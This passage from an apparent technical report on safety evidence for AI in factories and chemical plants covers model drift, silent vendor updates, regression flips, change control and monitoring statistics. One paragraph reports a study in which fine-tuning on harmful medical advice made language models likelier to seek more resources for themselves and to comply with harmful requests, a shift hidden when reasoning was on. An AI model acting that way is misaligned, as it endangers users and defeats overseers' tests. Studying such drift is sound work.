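Justified stops also slow production. At its normal pace of 159 seconds per motor, the Korean robot would have finished 108 motors in about 4 hours 46 minutes. It took about 24 minutes longer, mostly because of interruptions such as slowing or pausing for workers who came to load parts or collect motors.

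Designers can save time by slowing the arm only as much as the situation requires. All About Industries reports on a project in which cameras track a worker's body in three dimensions and the robot's permitted speed depends on which part of the body is near. But distinguishing a hand from a head usually takes a trained model, so saving time this way usually means putting more AI in the guard.

### When stopping is dangerous

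All these guards for robots work only if a robot is safe without power. Ding and colleagues show that a humanoid robot isn't, because it falls over if a guard cuts its power in mid-step. It has to use its own control software to keep its balance while it stops, and nobody has certified that software. The team built a cell with a conventional light curtain and safety controller, and could use established methods to account for every stage until the stop command reached the robot.

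The robot took up to a second to stop, and the whole chain took about 1.1 seconds with the measured delay of the wireless link. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers about 1.8 metres in that time, in a cell measuring only 3 by 1.5 metres. With the longest delay the settings allow, the chain takes almost 1.3 seconds and the person covers about two metres.

Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with the robot 12 times, and each time it stopped without losing its balance. By the rule for failure-free tests, this result supports a claim that the robot falls in at most about one in four stops. The control software of such a robot is part of the safety function, so engineers must assure it even if they add a guard.

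### What a perfect guard would leave to the AI

Suppose the guard in the robot cell always stopped the arm before anyone could touch it. The claim that the arm never hits anyone would then need no evidence about the model, even if the model gave different results on every run, failed often, coped badly with dust and was impossible to verify. The developers could replace the model without testing this claim again, provided that the new version could not affect the guard or the braking distance.

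The model's reliability and robustness would still matter for production, because a model that keeps steering the arm towards people would make the guard stop the arm repeatedly. With a real guard, which can miss people, they also matter for safety. If the guard misses 1 in 100 of the people the model misses, halving the model's misses halves the number of people hit, as long as that share stays the same. In the dust example the share would change, because most of the cases where both miss a person have a common cause.

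A perfect guard also protects only against the hazard its requirement covers. If the model swings the arm too fast and the gripper loses a casting, the casting may fly over the yellow line and hit someone standing outside the scanner's zones. The guard met its requirement, but the requirement did not cover this hazard. Engineers must extend the guard, for example with a fence or a lower speed limit, or find evidence about how the model handles castings.

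Similarly, at the chemical plant, a mechanical lock that keeps a line closed while it is under pressure would protect a technician even if the maintenance assistant's draft omitted the step to drain the line. The lock would not protect against a draft that specifies the wrong gasket, which might leak a week later. For that hazard, the plant still needs to know how often the assistant is wrong and whether anyone can tell when it is wrong.

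Traceability is necessary in any case. Bloomfield and Rushby count basic quality procedures and configuration management (control over which version of each part is in use) among the minimum requirements for trusting any system. If factory staff do not know which model is running, they cannot tell whether a sudden rise in stops comes from the model, the scanner or the way people now walk through the cell.

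## Why changing behaviour weakens safety evidence

Engineers test a system at one time and rely on the results later. The 2,000 staged entries in the robot cell show how one version of the camera network behaved with one camera, in the lighting and with the clothing people wore during those few weeks. If the network or the cell has changed since then, the results describe the earlier system, and the current one may behave differently.

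### Five sources of change

Even a frozen model is subject to drift, which is a change over time in the inputs it receives or in the relation between those inputs and the right answer. If the factory buys white overalls, the camera network starts to receive images unlike the ones it learned from. If a plant fits a new gearbox to a pump, a vibration that used to mean a damaged bearing may now be normal. The people who make these changes have no obvious reason to tell the engineers responsible for the model, and possibly nobody notices a slower change, such as ceiling lamps dimming over three years.

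Planned retraining is easier to notice. The developers collect new images, train a replacement network and tell the factory before installing it. They know that the network has changed, but not every way its behaviour has changed.

A vendor may update its product without its customers knowing. The company behind the maintenance assistant can replace the language model, edit the hidden instructions it adds to each request, or send some requests to a cheaper model. If it retires the model, the plant learns of the change from a notice or an error message.

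Some systems keep learning during operation. Suppose the camera network retrained itself every night on the day's images, using its own answers as labels. If it missed a kneeling worker, it would label the image "no person" and become more confident in the mistake. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes similar feedback in models that predict the consequences of a robot's actions, where errors can persist through later updates. Someone would have to check the network after each night's training to know what it had learned.

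Finally, an assistant's answers can change while its model stays the same. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add what they find to the question, and some keep notes from earlier conversations. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and no single component appears to have failed. A clerk who uploads a new manual knows that the collection has changed, but not which answers will change. Replacing the search software can also cause searches that used to work to fail, and *RAGFlip* (2026) measures how many do.

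### The argument in four steps

The case for distrusting old evidence runs as follows:

1. Evidence describes one version of a system in one set of conditions.
2. Versions and conditions change.
3. When they do, engineers usually have no useful limit on how far a trained model's behaviour can move.
4. Therefore the evidence does not carry over to the changed system without further work.

Few people would dispute the opening premise. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs measured results for the exact configuration in use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies the same rule to robots and says that evidence for one configuration "cannot be presumed valid after a material change". In industry, DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* says that one-time assessments cannot manage the risks of AI.

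Old evidence can still be useful after a change. In the robot cell, for example, the braking tests still hold after the developers replace the camera network. But anyone who wants to reuse a result has to explain why the change did not affect it. The work this takes depends on how often changes occur and how much they alter behaviour.

### Frozen models that aged

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, studied what happens when nobody retrains a model. They trained four kinds of model on each of 32 datasets, which made 128 combinations. The data covered flight delays, hospital waiting times, share prices and the weather in Basel, and none of it came from a factory.

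For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained the model on a year of data up to a random date *t*₀ and then measured its error on data from *dT* days later. They report the relative error

*E* = MSE(*t*₀ + *dT*) / MSE(*t*₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared errors have doubled since training.

Model quality declined with age in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others did well for a long time and then deteriorated suddenly. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year of accurate predictions, while a simple linear model stayed accurate for several years. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew, so an average would have hidden the decline.

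Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted, and they found no particular change in the data that explained the breakdowns. Some models also performed well on data that did drift. Monitoring only a model's inputs could therefore produce false alarms and miss real failures.

The 91% figure is a poor guide to the camera network because it includes slight declines as well as severe ones, and because people's appearance changes more slowly than share prices. The abrupt failures are more relevant to a safety case, because they show that good performance one year does not guarantee good performance the next.

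### Different answers under the same name

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early study of vendors' updates. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by asking whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, as half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The June version of GPT-4 labelled almost every number composite and correctly identified only about 12 of the 500 primes. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because it left out the requested step-by-step working. The fall in accuracy may therefore reflect a change in how the model answered more than a loss of mathematical ability, but either would disrupt software that relied on the old answers. The comparison is between two separately dated versions, so it shows how much an update can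 change behaviour, but not that a dated version changed by itself.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) later looked for changes that vendors had not announced. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 language-model services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of each reply. Server load makes these probabilities fluctuate, so they counted a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

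The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or 0.86 per service per year. None of OpenAI's 19 services showed a suspected change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new processor or new software, and no provider confirmed the details of any change. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to share details, though one said it makes changes regularly.

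A shift in probabilities may be harmless, but two studies from 2026 report large differences in behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares its October tests of ChatGPT-5 with another team's August tests under the same model name. In August, the model showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Differences between the teams' procedures could have contributed, but this is less likely because the results for ChatGPT-4o hardly changed.

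The other case involves a model with a date in its name, which users would expect to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment that used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate AI agents. The measured effect averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper infers from these results that a silent update is the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the test software could also produce a string of exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the model under the same name between June and December 2025.

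Customers can do little to settle such questions. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine model providers disclose. All nine offer version names of some kind, and seven publish safety measurements. None gives outsiders a way to check that the model now in use is the one in the published safety evaluation. Even if the model's parameters stay fixed, the provider can change the instructions, filters and routing around it. Providers intend some names to be reassigned to different models, and "deepseek-chat" referred to several in succession over 19 months. Only two of the nine providers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. One person scored the providers, though a co-author checked the evidence for the scores.

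### When a vendor withdraws a model

When a vendor retires a model, its users must change to another on a date the vendor sets. The company in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) has faced this roughly every 12 months. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied how open-source projects handled retirements, using 3,933 code changes that mentioned models or services already shut down. After correcting for mismatches, Kim estimates that 82% of the moves to another model came after the shutdown date.

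This does not mean that 82% of the applications broke. Two people who checked a sample classed only 40% of the late moves as repairs to something in service, and some projects may not have been in active use. A chemical plant would probably also plan more carefully than the average open-source project. Longer notice seems to help. 89% of the moves came late after Anthropic's notices of about two to four months, compared with 13% after OpenAI's one-year notice for its Assistants service.

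Some of the failures were silent. When the model behind one dog-breed identification application became unavailable, the error-handling code hid the problem by answering "Golden Retriever" every time. An assistant that showed the last stored draft when its model was unavailable would be far more dangerous than one that stopped working.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Even a careful update that raises accuracy can break cases that used to work. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such a case a negative flip, meaning that the old model was right and the new one is wrong. A positive flip is the opposite. If both rates are shares of all test cases, then

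change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

Suppose the developers retrain the camera network and its errors on the 2,000 test images fall from ten to five. It may have corrected nine old errors and made four new ones. The positive flip rate is then 0.45%, the negative flip rate is 0.20%, and accuracy rises by 0.25 percentage points. If the four new errors all show people crouching next to the arm, the more accurate network may be more dangerous. The developers will see this only if they compare the two versions image by image.

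An update to an image classifier can flip even answers that the old model gave with high confidence, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025).

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the effect in three upgrades between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model 900 questions on science, mathematics and following instructions, 50 times each, which helps separate real changes from chance variation between runs.

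In all nine combinations of upgrade and test, performance reliably improved on some questions and reliably worsened on others. Performance reliably worsened on up to 8.3% of the questions in combinations where the average score rose, by up to 7.3 percentage points, and reliably improved on up to 10.7% in those where the average fell.

Engineers could do much less testing if they could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict this for five updates of smaller, publicly downloadable models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Depending on the update, the old model had solved 43 to 125 tasks in one programming test, and the new model failed 10 to 17 of those. Every update therefore broke at least 8% of the tasks the old model had solved, although each model had only one attempt at each task.

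The new model's confidence was the best warning for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities from the two versions added more. No signal was best for every task and every update, and combining several rarely helped. Engineers therefore cannot safely limit a retest to the cases that look risky. The chemical plant also could not calculate most of these signals, because they require access to the internals of both models.

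Part of the damage from a model update comes from prompts that users wrote for the old model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compares how well successive versions in six model families judge search results, using two prompts. With one prompt, new versions in nearly all the families misjudged many more of the results that old versions had got right than they did with the other prompt.

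People adapt to a particular version as well. If technicians have learned that the assistant sometimes names the wrong gasket but never omits the step to drain the line, they will check the gaskets. After an update, the assistant may make different mistakes. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes how users' knowledge of a system's weaknesses can go out of date without their noticing. Any safety case that relies on technicians to catch bad drafts depends on that knowledge.

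### The missing bound

These studies show that behaviour can change. Engineers would need to retest less if they could calculate a limit on how much it changes, but for neural networks such limits are usually too loose to use.

Suppose one step of a network computes a score by multiplying 10,000 inputs *x*ᵢ, each between 0 and 1, by weights *w*ᵢ and adding up the results. Retraining changes each weight by at most 0.001. The score for a given image can then change by at most

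Σ |Δ*w*ᵢ| · *x*ᵢ ≤ 10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If scores run from −5 to 5 and 0 separates "person" from "no person", this limit allows the classification of every image to change. In practice, many of the changes would cancel out and most scores would move very little. But the calculation cannot show which scores would move more, and in a network with many layers, each layer can amplify the changes from the one before.

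Training can also change behaviour unrelated to its purpose. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small language models further on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then asked them about other things, such as whether they would take an option that expanded their own resources. Harmful medical advice made both models more likely to choose these options and to comply with harmful requests. Correct advice had a much smaller effect. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not change, because the effect was concentrated in a few of them.

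One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with it off they got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. An operator who switched off reasoning to save money could expose a problem that every earlier test, run with reasoning on, had missed. Kaplan caused these shifts on purpose, so the results show that an update can cause them, but not how often ordinary updates do.

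### Effects on each property

The sources of change do not weaken all the evidence equally. The table shows what each does to five of the properties.

| Source of change | Repeatability | Reliability | Robustness | Validity | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift around a frozen model | Unchanged: the same image still gets the same score | Can fall as difficult inputs become more common | The model tolerates as much as before, but everyday conditions may move closer to its limits | Old test cases may no longer represent actual use | Proofs still hold, but real inputs may leave the range they cover |
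| Planned retraining | Each version can be repeatable, but the two can disagree | The count of failure-free hours restarts | Needs measuring again | Tests stay valid if use has not changed and the test images stay out of the training set | Engineers must redo proofs for the new parameters |
| Vendor's update or retirement | Users cannot reproduce old answers once the old version is gone | The count restarts, perhaps without the user's knowledge | Unknown until someone retests | Tests may still fit the job, but the user's instructions may not suit the new model | Users cannot confirm which version they tested |
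| Learning during operation | The same input can get a new answer after each adjustment | There is no fixed system whose failures engineers can count | Can improve, or fade for conditions that have become rare | The system may learn from wrong labels or the wrong goal | A proof covers the parameters at one moment |
| Memory or retrieved documents | Holds only if the documents and stored notes count as part of the input | Depends on the documents, and earlier tasks can affect later ones | One misleading document can spoil many answers | The answer key can go out of date along with the manuals | Checks of the model do not cover the documents |

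### The cost in testing hours

A claim of at most one dangerous failure per million hours needs about three million hours without a failure. If every update resets the count, the cells must accumulate all those hours between two updates:

number of cells = 3,000,000 / hours between updates

A quarter has 2,190 hours, so a quarterly update requires about 1,370 identical cells running continuously. Monthly updates require about 4,110, and yearly updates require 343.

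Even with 1,370 cells, the company would finish collecting evidence for each version only on the day the next update arrived, so no version would ever be in use with complete evidence. To finish within the first month of each quarter, the company would need 4,110 cells. A factory with a single cell could at best support a claim of one dangerous failure per 730 hours, or about one a month, before the next update required it to start again.

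The calculation also assumes that the cells are identical. If each cell learns during operation, the cells gradually become different systems, and engineers can no longer simply add their hours together. Ferrario and Hatherley mention such differences between sites.

Developers can shorten the wait for new evidence by testing a new version on recorded images before they install it. Many computers can run these tests at once, but someone has to establish where the people were in each recording, and the recordings cover only past conditions. If the developers also use the failures to improve the network, the recordings are no longer an independent test. Losing the earlier evidence matters less if a conventional guard supports most of the safety claim.

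### Freezing the model

Keeping the model unchanged removes much of the problem for the camera network. The factory has the model file and its own computer, so it can rule out retraining and learning during operation, and failure-free hours can accumulate for years.

The surroundings of a frozen network still change, as they did in the study by Vela and colleagues. Freezing also preserves known faults. If the network misses people who carry white panels, the factory must accept the fault, keep panels out of the cell, or update the network and lose some of the safety evidence for it.

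The chemical plant cannot freeze a model unless it has its own copy. A program can keep using an old software library, but, as Kim points out, every request to a retired model fails from the shutdown date. The plant can avoid this by running a model with published parameters on its own computers. Renting the same model from a hosting company gives less protection against change, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected affected models of this kind. Even on the plant's own computers, the assistant's answers would still change with the manuals it searches, which the plant would want to update when the equipment changes.

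### Ordinary software changes too

Safety evidence for conventional software also describes one version, yet engineers don't treat that evidence as worthless every time they patch the software. Even a one-line patch can have effects far from the line, for example by altering the timing or overwriting memory that another part uses.

The difference is how well engineers can limit the effects of a change. Suppose a programmer changes how the arm's program handles a jammed gripper. A colleague can compare the two versions and confirm that the code for closing the brake is identical. She can also trace which data the changed code can reach and rerun the tests for the affected parts. She can then argue that the rest of the program behaves as before, and although that argument could be wrong, others can check it.

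Retraining may change almost every parameter of the camera network, and the network has no separate parts for reviewers to compare. Developers can restrict training to a small share of the parameters, but those still influence the scores for every image. The engineers therefore cannot identify a region of behaviour that the update did not affect, and the failure of Sheng and Lu's signals suggests that they cannot reliably predict the damage either. Engineers may have nearly as much difficulty with a large, tangled conventional program.

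## Maintaining and tracing a system so that evidence survives a change

Engineers can limit how much evidence they lose to a change if they keep good records, plan changes in advance and test for damage in the right places.

### Maintainability, traceability and auditability

A maintainable system can be changed and still meet the requirements that have not changed. The camera network's developers can swap the model file in a minute, but they must also be able to show that the arm still stops in time for the people it stopped for before.

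Showing that evidence still applies after a change requires traceability, which links each test result to the exact version tested. If a factory's computer holds three model files and a folder of test results labelled "new network", nobody can tell which file the results describe. Traceability is still necessary when every test is repeated, because the new results must also be linked to an identifiable version.

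Auditability means that someone outside the team can check those links from the records. At the factory, an auditor could calculate the checksum of the installed file, compare it with the one in the test report, and rerun ten of the stored tests. Maintainability requires auditability as well as traceability, because if the records don't allow these checks, an outsider has to take the developers' word that the new network still meets the old requirements.

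### Records for the maintenance assistant

Pan and colleagues want operators to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow and retest the parts it affects. They also recommend a written reliability case that lists the events that require new tests.

Suppose the chemical plant tested the maintenance assistant in March with 300 questions about pressurised lines, and every draft included the step to drain the line. In June someone wants to rely on that result. The plant needs these records from both months:

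| Item | What to record | A change that could spoil the old result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor, full version name, date of each request | The vendor assigns the same name to another model |
| Prompt | Exact standing instructions and the text placed around each question | Someone adds "keep it short", and the assistant drops steps |
| Documents | Revision of each manual, version of the search software, passages found for each question, stored notes | A new manual moves the draining step to another chapter |
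| Tools | Version and data format of the equipment database, and what the assistant may read or change | The database starts giving pressures in other units |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, reasoning on or off | A lower length limit cuts off the end of the draft |
| Test | Questions, answer key, and who judged the drafts | A different judge overlooks missing steps |

When one row differs, part of the result may still be usable. If 40 of the 300 questions drew on a manual that has since changed, the plant can rerun only those 40, provided it checks that the search software still finds the same passages for the other 260. Without a record of the passages, it would have to rerun all 300.

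Even if every row matches, the plant cannot record the vendor's hidden instructions or confirm which model answered. It could repeat 50 of the March questions every week. That check would reveal a drastic change but probably miss a small one, because 50 good drafts only support the claim that at most about one in 17 omits the step.

### Change control step by step

Change control is an agreed procedure for making and approving changes. Suppose the developers want to retrain the camera network because it misses people who carry white panels.

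1. Describe the change. The developers write down that version 2 will replace version 1, that they will add 3,000 images of people with panels, and that they expect no other difference in behaviour. They set the pass marks before training, so that they cannot adjust them to fit the results.
2. Find the claims it touches. The new network may affect the claim that recognition takes at most 0.2 seconds. It cannot affect the 0.3 seconds for braking, because the brake, the load and the arm's speed stay the same. The engineers record this reasoning so that a reviewer can challenge it.
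3. Retest those claims. The engineers repeat the staged entries, with and without panels, and compare the two versions image by image.
4. Release in stages. Version 2 runs beside version 1 for a few weeks without controlling the arm, and staff examine every entry on which the two disagree. The factory then installs it in one cell before the others.
5. Keep a way back. The factory keeps version 1, its software and a computer that can run it, and practises the switch. Going back restores the old evidence only if the surroundings have not changed either.

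The chemical plant may be unable to return to an old model, because the vendor can withdraw it. The plant could fall back on the printed procedures that technicians used before, but someone would have to keep them up to date.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a reusable form of argument for systems that keep changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its main claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a given update. Four things support the claim:

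- a formal procedure governs updates and the return to an earlier version;
- the new version shows no statistically significant degradation on safety tests compared with the old one;
- safety performance indicators stay within bounds that the operator declared in advance;
- an audit trail shows that someone revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

A safety performance indicator is a figure that staff measure during operation and link to a particular claim. One for the robot cell could be the share of entries in which recognition takes longer than 0.15 seconds.

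The comparison between versions is the weak point, because a small test can fail to find a significant difference even when the versions differ. If version 1 misses one person in 1,000 and version 2 misses two, testing each on 2,000 entries would produce about two and four misses, a gap that chance easily produces. It is safer to require evidence that any increase in the miss rate is below a stated margin. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another pattern, which compares an AI system with human reviewers. Their only worked case study, on government tenders, applies that pattern, so they have not yet tried the continuous-evolution pattern on a real system.

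### Predetermined change control plans

The most developed official scheme for planned changes comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before manufacturers may sell them, and some later changes need a new application. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI device can include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again for each one. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and its slides give the legal basis as section 515C of the main US law on food, drugs and devices, added in 2022. The next section covers the EU AI Act's rule for changes planned in advance.

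In the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes. The Modification Protocol describes how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and install the update. The Impact Assessment assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and describes how the maker will reduce the risks. The guidance is not binding, and makers may use another approach that satisfies the law.

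In a related draft that covers all medical devices, the FDA asks for criteria set in advance and recommends a table that links each change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, 2024). According to King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the FDA also says that a change control plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications". Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

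A factory could borrow this structure. Its table for the camera network might look like this:

| Planned change | Protocol | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Add images of new work clothes | 3,000 staged entries in those clothes, plus all the old tests | No missed person |
| Add images of people carrying loads | 3,000 staged entries with loads, plus all the old tests | No missed person |
| Install a newer camera | Old and new cameras side by side for four weeks | No entry that only the new camera misses |

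Training the network to ignore driverless trolleys would need a full review, because it changes what the safety function is supposed to do.

The main advantage is that people choose the limits before they have a new version they are eager to install. But a plan describes only the intended change. Retraining on new work clothes could also change how the network classifies kneeling people, and only tests can reveal that. The chemical plant cannot write such a plan for updates that the vendor does not announce.

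### Regression tests by subgroup

A regression test checks whether something that worked before still works. A network can become more accurate overall but less accurate for some people, so engineers should report the test results separately for subgroups such as kneeling workers.

The method depends on someone having thought of the subgroup, labelled its images correctly and included enough of them. If only 40 of the 2,000 test images show kneeling workers, even a perfect result on them supports only a claim that the system misses no more than about one in 13. A claim of one in 1,000 requires 3,000 independent cases per subgroup with no misses, or 60,000 for twenty subgroups. Twenty independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Engineers can use fresh images to retest any subgroup that looks worse.

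### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers often argue that a new version is at least as good as the old one, so the old one's record supports it too. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) puts this argument into mathematical form. It uses the conservative Bayesian inference described earlier to combine what an assessor knows about the old system with limited prior knowledge about the new one. According to a summary, the paper also exposes possible fallacies in informal versions of the argument.

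A small invented example shows how such reasoning can go wrong. Suppose each version of the camera network misses either one person in 10,000 ("good") or one in 100 ("bad"). Before seeing any results, an assessor holds these beliefs:

| | New version good | New version bad |
|---|---|---|
| Old version good | 20% | 10% |
| Old version bad | 50% | 20% |

The new version is worse than the old one only in the top right cell, so the assessor is 90% confident that it is at least as good. The old version then handles 1,000 entries without a miss. A good version does this about 90% of the time and a bad one almost never, so the probability of the bottom row, where the old version is bad, falls to nearly zero. In the top row, the odds are two to one that the new version is good. The assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as good as the old one therefore falls from 90% to 67%, and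 the probability that it is good falls from 70% to 67%.

The old version's excellent record did not support its replacement, because the assessor had expected an improvement mainly on the assumption that the old version was bad. An assessor who keeps the 90% confidence in an improvement and adds the clean record to it overstates the evidence for the new version. The argument from the old record is stronger when there is a specific reason to expect the new version to share the old one's strengths. Unchanged code can be such a reason, but retraining may leave almost nothing in a network unchanged.

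### A safe range for the parameters

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates in advance how far a model's parameters may move. The method gives each parameter a lowest and a highest permitted value, and these ranges form a box around the current parameters. An interval calculation then finds a lower limit on the accuracy of every network in the box on a set of test examples. The method enlarges the box as long as this limit stays above the required accuracy. Developers can then train on any data, provided that they move any parameter that leaves the box back to its edge.

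The earlier example of a score with 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1 shows the principle. If an image has a score of 3 and the dividing line is 0, its classification cannot change as long as no weight moves by more than *d*, where

10,000 × *d* < 3

so *d* must be below 0.0003. The box protects old behaviour, but it may leave too little room to learn anything new. In one test on handwritten digits, a network restricted to a plain box reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. Data from that second task showed which parameters needed more room, and with this help the accuracy reached 73%.

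The guarantee assumes that the test examples are independent and come from the same distribution as actual use. With *N* examples and 95% confidence, the accuracy on new examples could be lower than the calculated limit by

√(ln 20 / 2*N*)

For 2,000 images the margin is 2.7 percentage points, so a guaranteed 99.5% on the test images becomes 96.8% in use. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images.

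Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network for digits and on the final layer of a larger image classifier. For language models, they updated only a simple classifier on the models' fixed outputs. Accuracy was often comparable to that of methods without guarantees, but the calculated limits become looser as networks get deeper or wider, which can effectively freeze the early layers. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy, so an update could correct some errors and introduce as many new ones on kneeling workers. Engineers could calculate a separate box for kneeling workers and stay inside both, but that would leave even less room for learning.

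### Declared change envelopes

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, test whether an update changed a model's decisions only where its developers intended. Before training, the developers declare a set of inputs, the envelope, such as all medical questions. They publish a short code calculated from the declaration, so that they cannot redraw the envelope later. After training, they run both versions on ordinary requests and measure the leakage:

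*λ* = P(the two versions decide differently | the input is outside the envelope)

This comparison doesn't require anyone to know the right answers. If 451 requests outside the envelope show no difference, the developers can be 95% confident that leakage is at most 2%. Under the rule for failure-free tests, only about 150 requests would be needed, but the extra requests let the developers check the results at any time and stop when they have enough. If they fix the 2% limit in advance, 172 are sufficient. The method assumes that the requests are independent samples of actual use and were not used to train or select the update.

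The main experiments used multiple-choice and classification questions. One update trained a model on medical questions, another on legal ones, and a third taught it a new policy of filing science and technology news under business. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. "Anchored" training adds a penalty for departing from the old model's probabilities on a sample of ordinary questions.

| Update | Intended gain, ordinary training | Leakage, ordinary training | Intended gain, anchored | Leakage, anchored |
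|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 2.2 points | 9.9% | 2.2 points | 3.3% |
| Legal | 8.1 points | 9.5% | 6.9 points | 2.2% |
| News policy | 82.7 points | 21.8% | 84.3 points | 1.6% |

Running the unchanged model with different batches altered 0.7% of decisions, so rounding explains little of the leakage. The ordinary medical update raised accuracy outside its envelope by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of the decisions there switched between right and wrong, which a comparison of accuracy would not have shown. In the news update, the model partly learned to prefer a certain answer letter, and accuracy outside the envelope fell by 10.5 points.

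None of these ordinary updates met even a 5% limit on leakage. With anchoring, all three met that limit on both Qwen and a Llama model, after 200 to 1,750 requests. The method failed on open-ended chat, where simply batching requests differently changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's replies. The plant therefore cannot use it to certify the maintenance assistant's drafts, but could try it on a yes-or-no output such as "this line must be drained first".

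Outside the envelope, the new version can be wrong only if the old one was wrong or the decision changed, so

new error rate ≤ old error rate + *λ*

If the old camera network missed one person in 1,000, a leakage limit of 2% lets the engineers claim only that the new one misses at most 21 in 1,000. They would also have to measure leakage on images that contain people, because most images show an empty cell and would hide changes in how well the network detects people. Limits from successive updates add up, so after twenty updates with a 5% limit each, the total is 100% and no longer constrains the miss rate.

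### What monitoring can detect

Since these methods leave so much uncertain, engineers also need to watch the system after a change. Suppose the network's miss rate rises from *p*₀ to *p*₁. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, staff must check about

*n* = (1.645√*p*₀ + 0.84√*p*₁)² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

cases. This approximation holds for low rates when *p*₀ is already known. A doubling from one to two in 1,000 takes about 8,000 cases, in which staff would expect eight misses at the old rate and 16 at the new one. At one entry an hour, that is 11 months. A tenfold rise is much easier to notice and takes only about 300 entries, or less than two weeks.

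Detecting a doubling in the rate of dangerous failures, from one to two in a million, takes about 8 million cases, or some 900 years for one cell. A company with 1,000 cells would need 11 months, and should expect about 16 dangerous failures in that time. Counting failures therefore cannot protect people from a modest increase in a rare dangerous failure. The company should investigate the first such failure rather than wait for the count to become statistically significant.

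The calculation also assumes that a person or a sensor checks every case. At the chemical plant, a technician who checked 20 drafts a day would need 400 working days to check 8,000.

Staff who check the figures every day need a method designed for repeated checks. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, developers recalculated an ordinary 95% limit after every five requests and accepted an update as soon as it passed. They wrongly accepted 33% of updates that were exactly at the permitted limit, instead of the intended 5%. Ordinary alarm thresholds have the same problem when they are checked repeatedly.

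### Near misses and other precursors

Supporters of monitoring can reply that staff can track more frequent events that precede dangerous failures, instead of waiting for the failures themselves. In the robot cell, one such event could be recognition that takes longer than 0.15 seconds. If this happens in one entry in 100, staff can notice a doubling of that rate after about 800 entries, or roughly five weeks. Safety performance indicators are well suited to this, especially if the safety case also states what staff must do when an indicator leaves its bounds, such as slowing the arm or going back to version 1.

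The reply is right about speed, but a precursor is a reliable measure of danger only if the ratio of accidents to precursors stays the same. Suppose the system is slow to recognise a person in one entry in 100, and the arm hits someone in one of every 10,000 slow recognitions. That gives one collision per million entries. If slow recognitions double, collisions double only if the second ratio holds, and an update can change it. Checking that ratio directly would require collisions, which the factory is trying to avoid. A rise in slow recognitions is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a steady figure is weak evidence that the cell is still safe.

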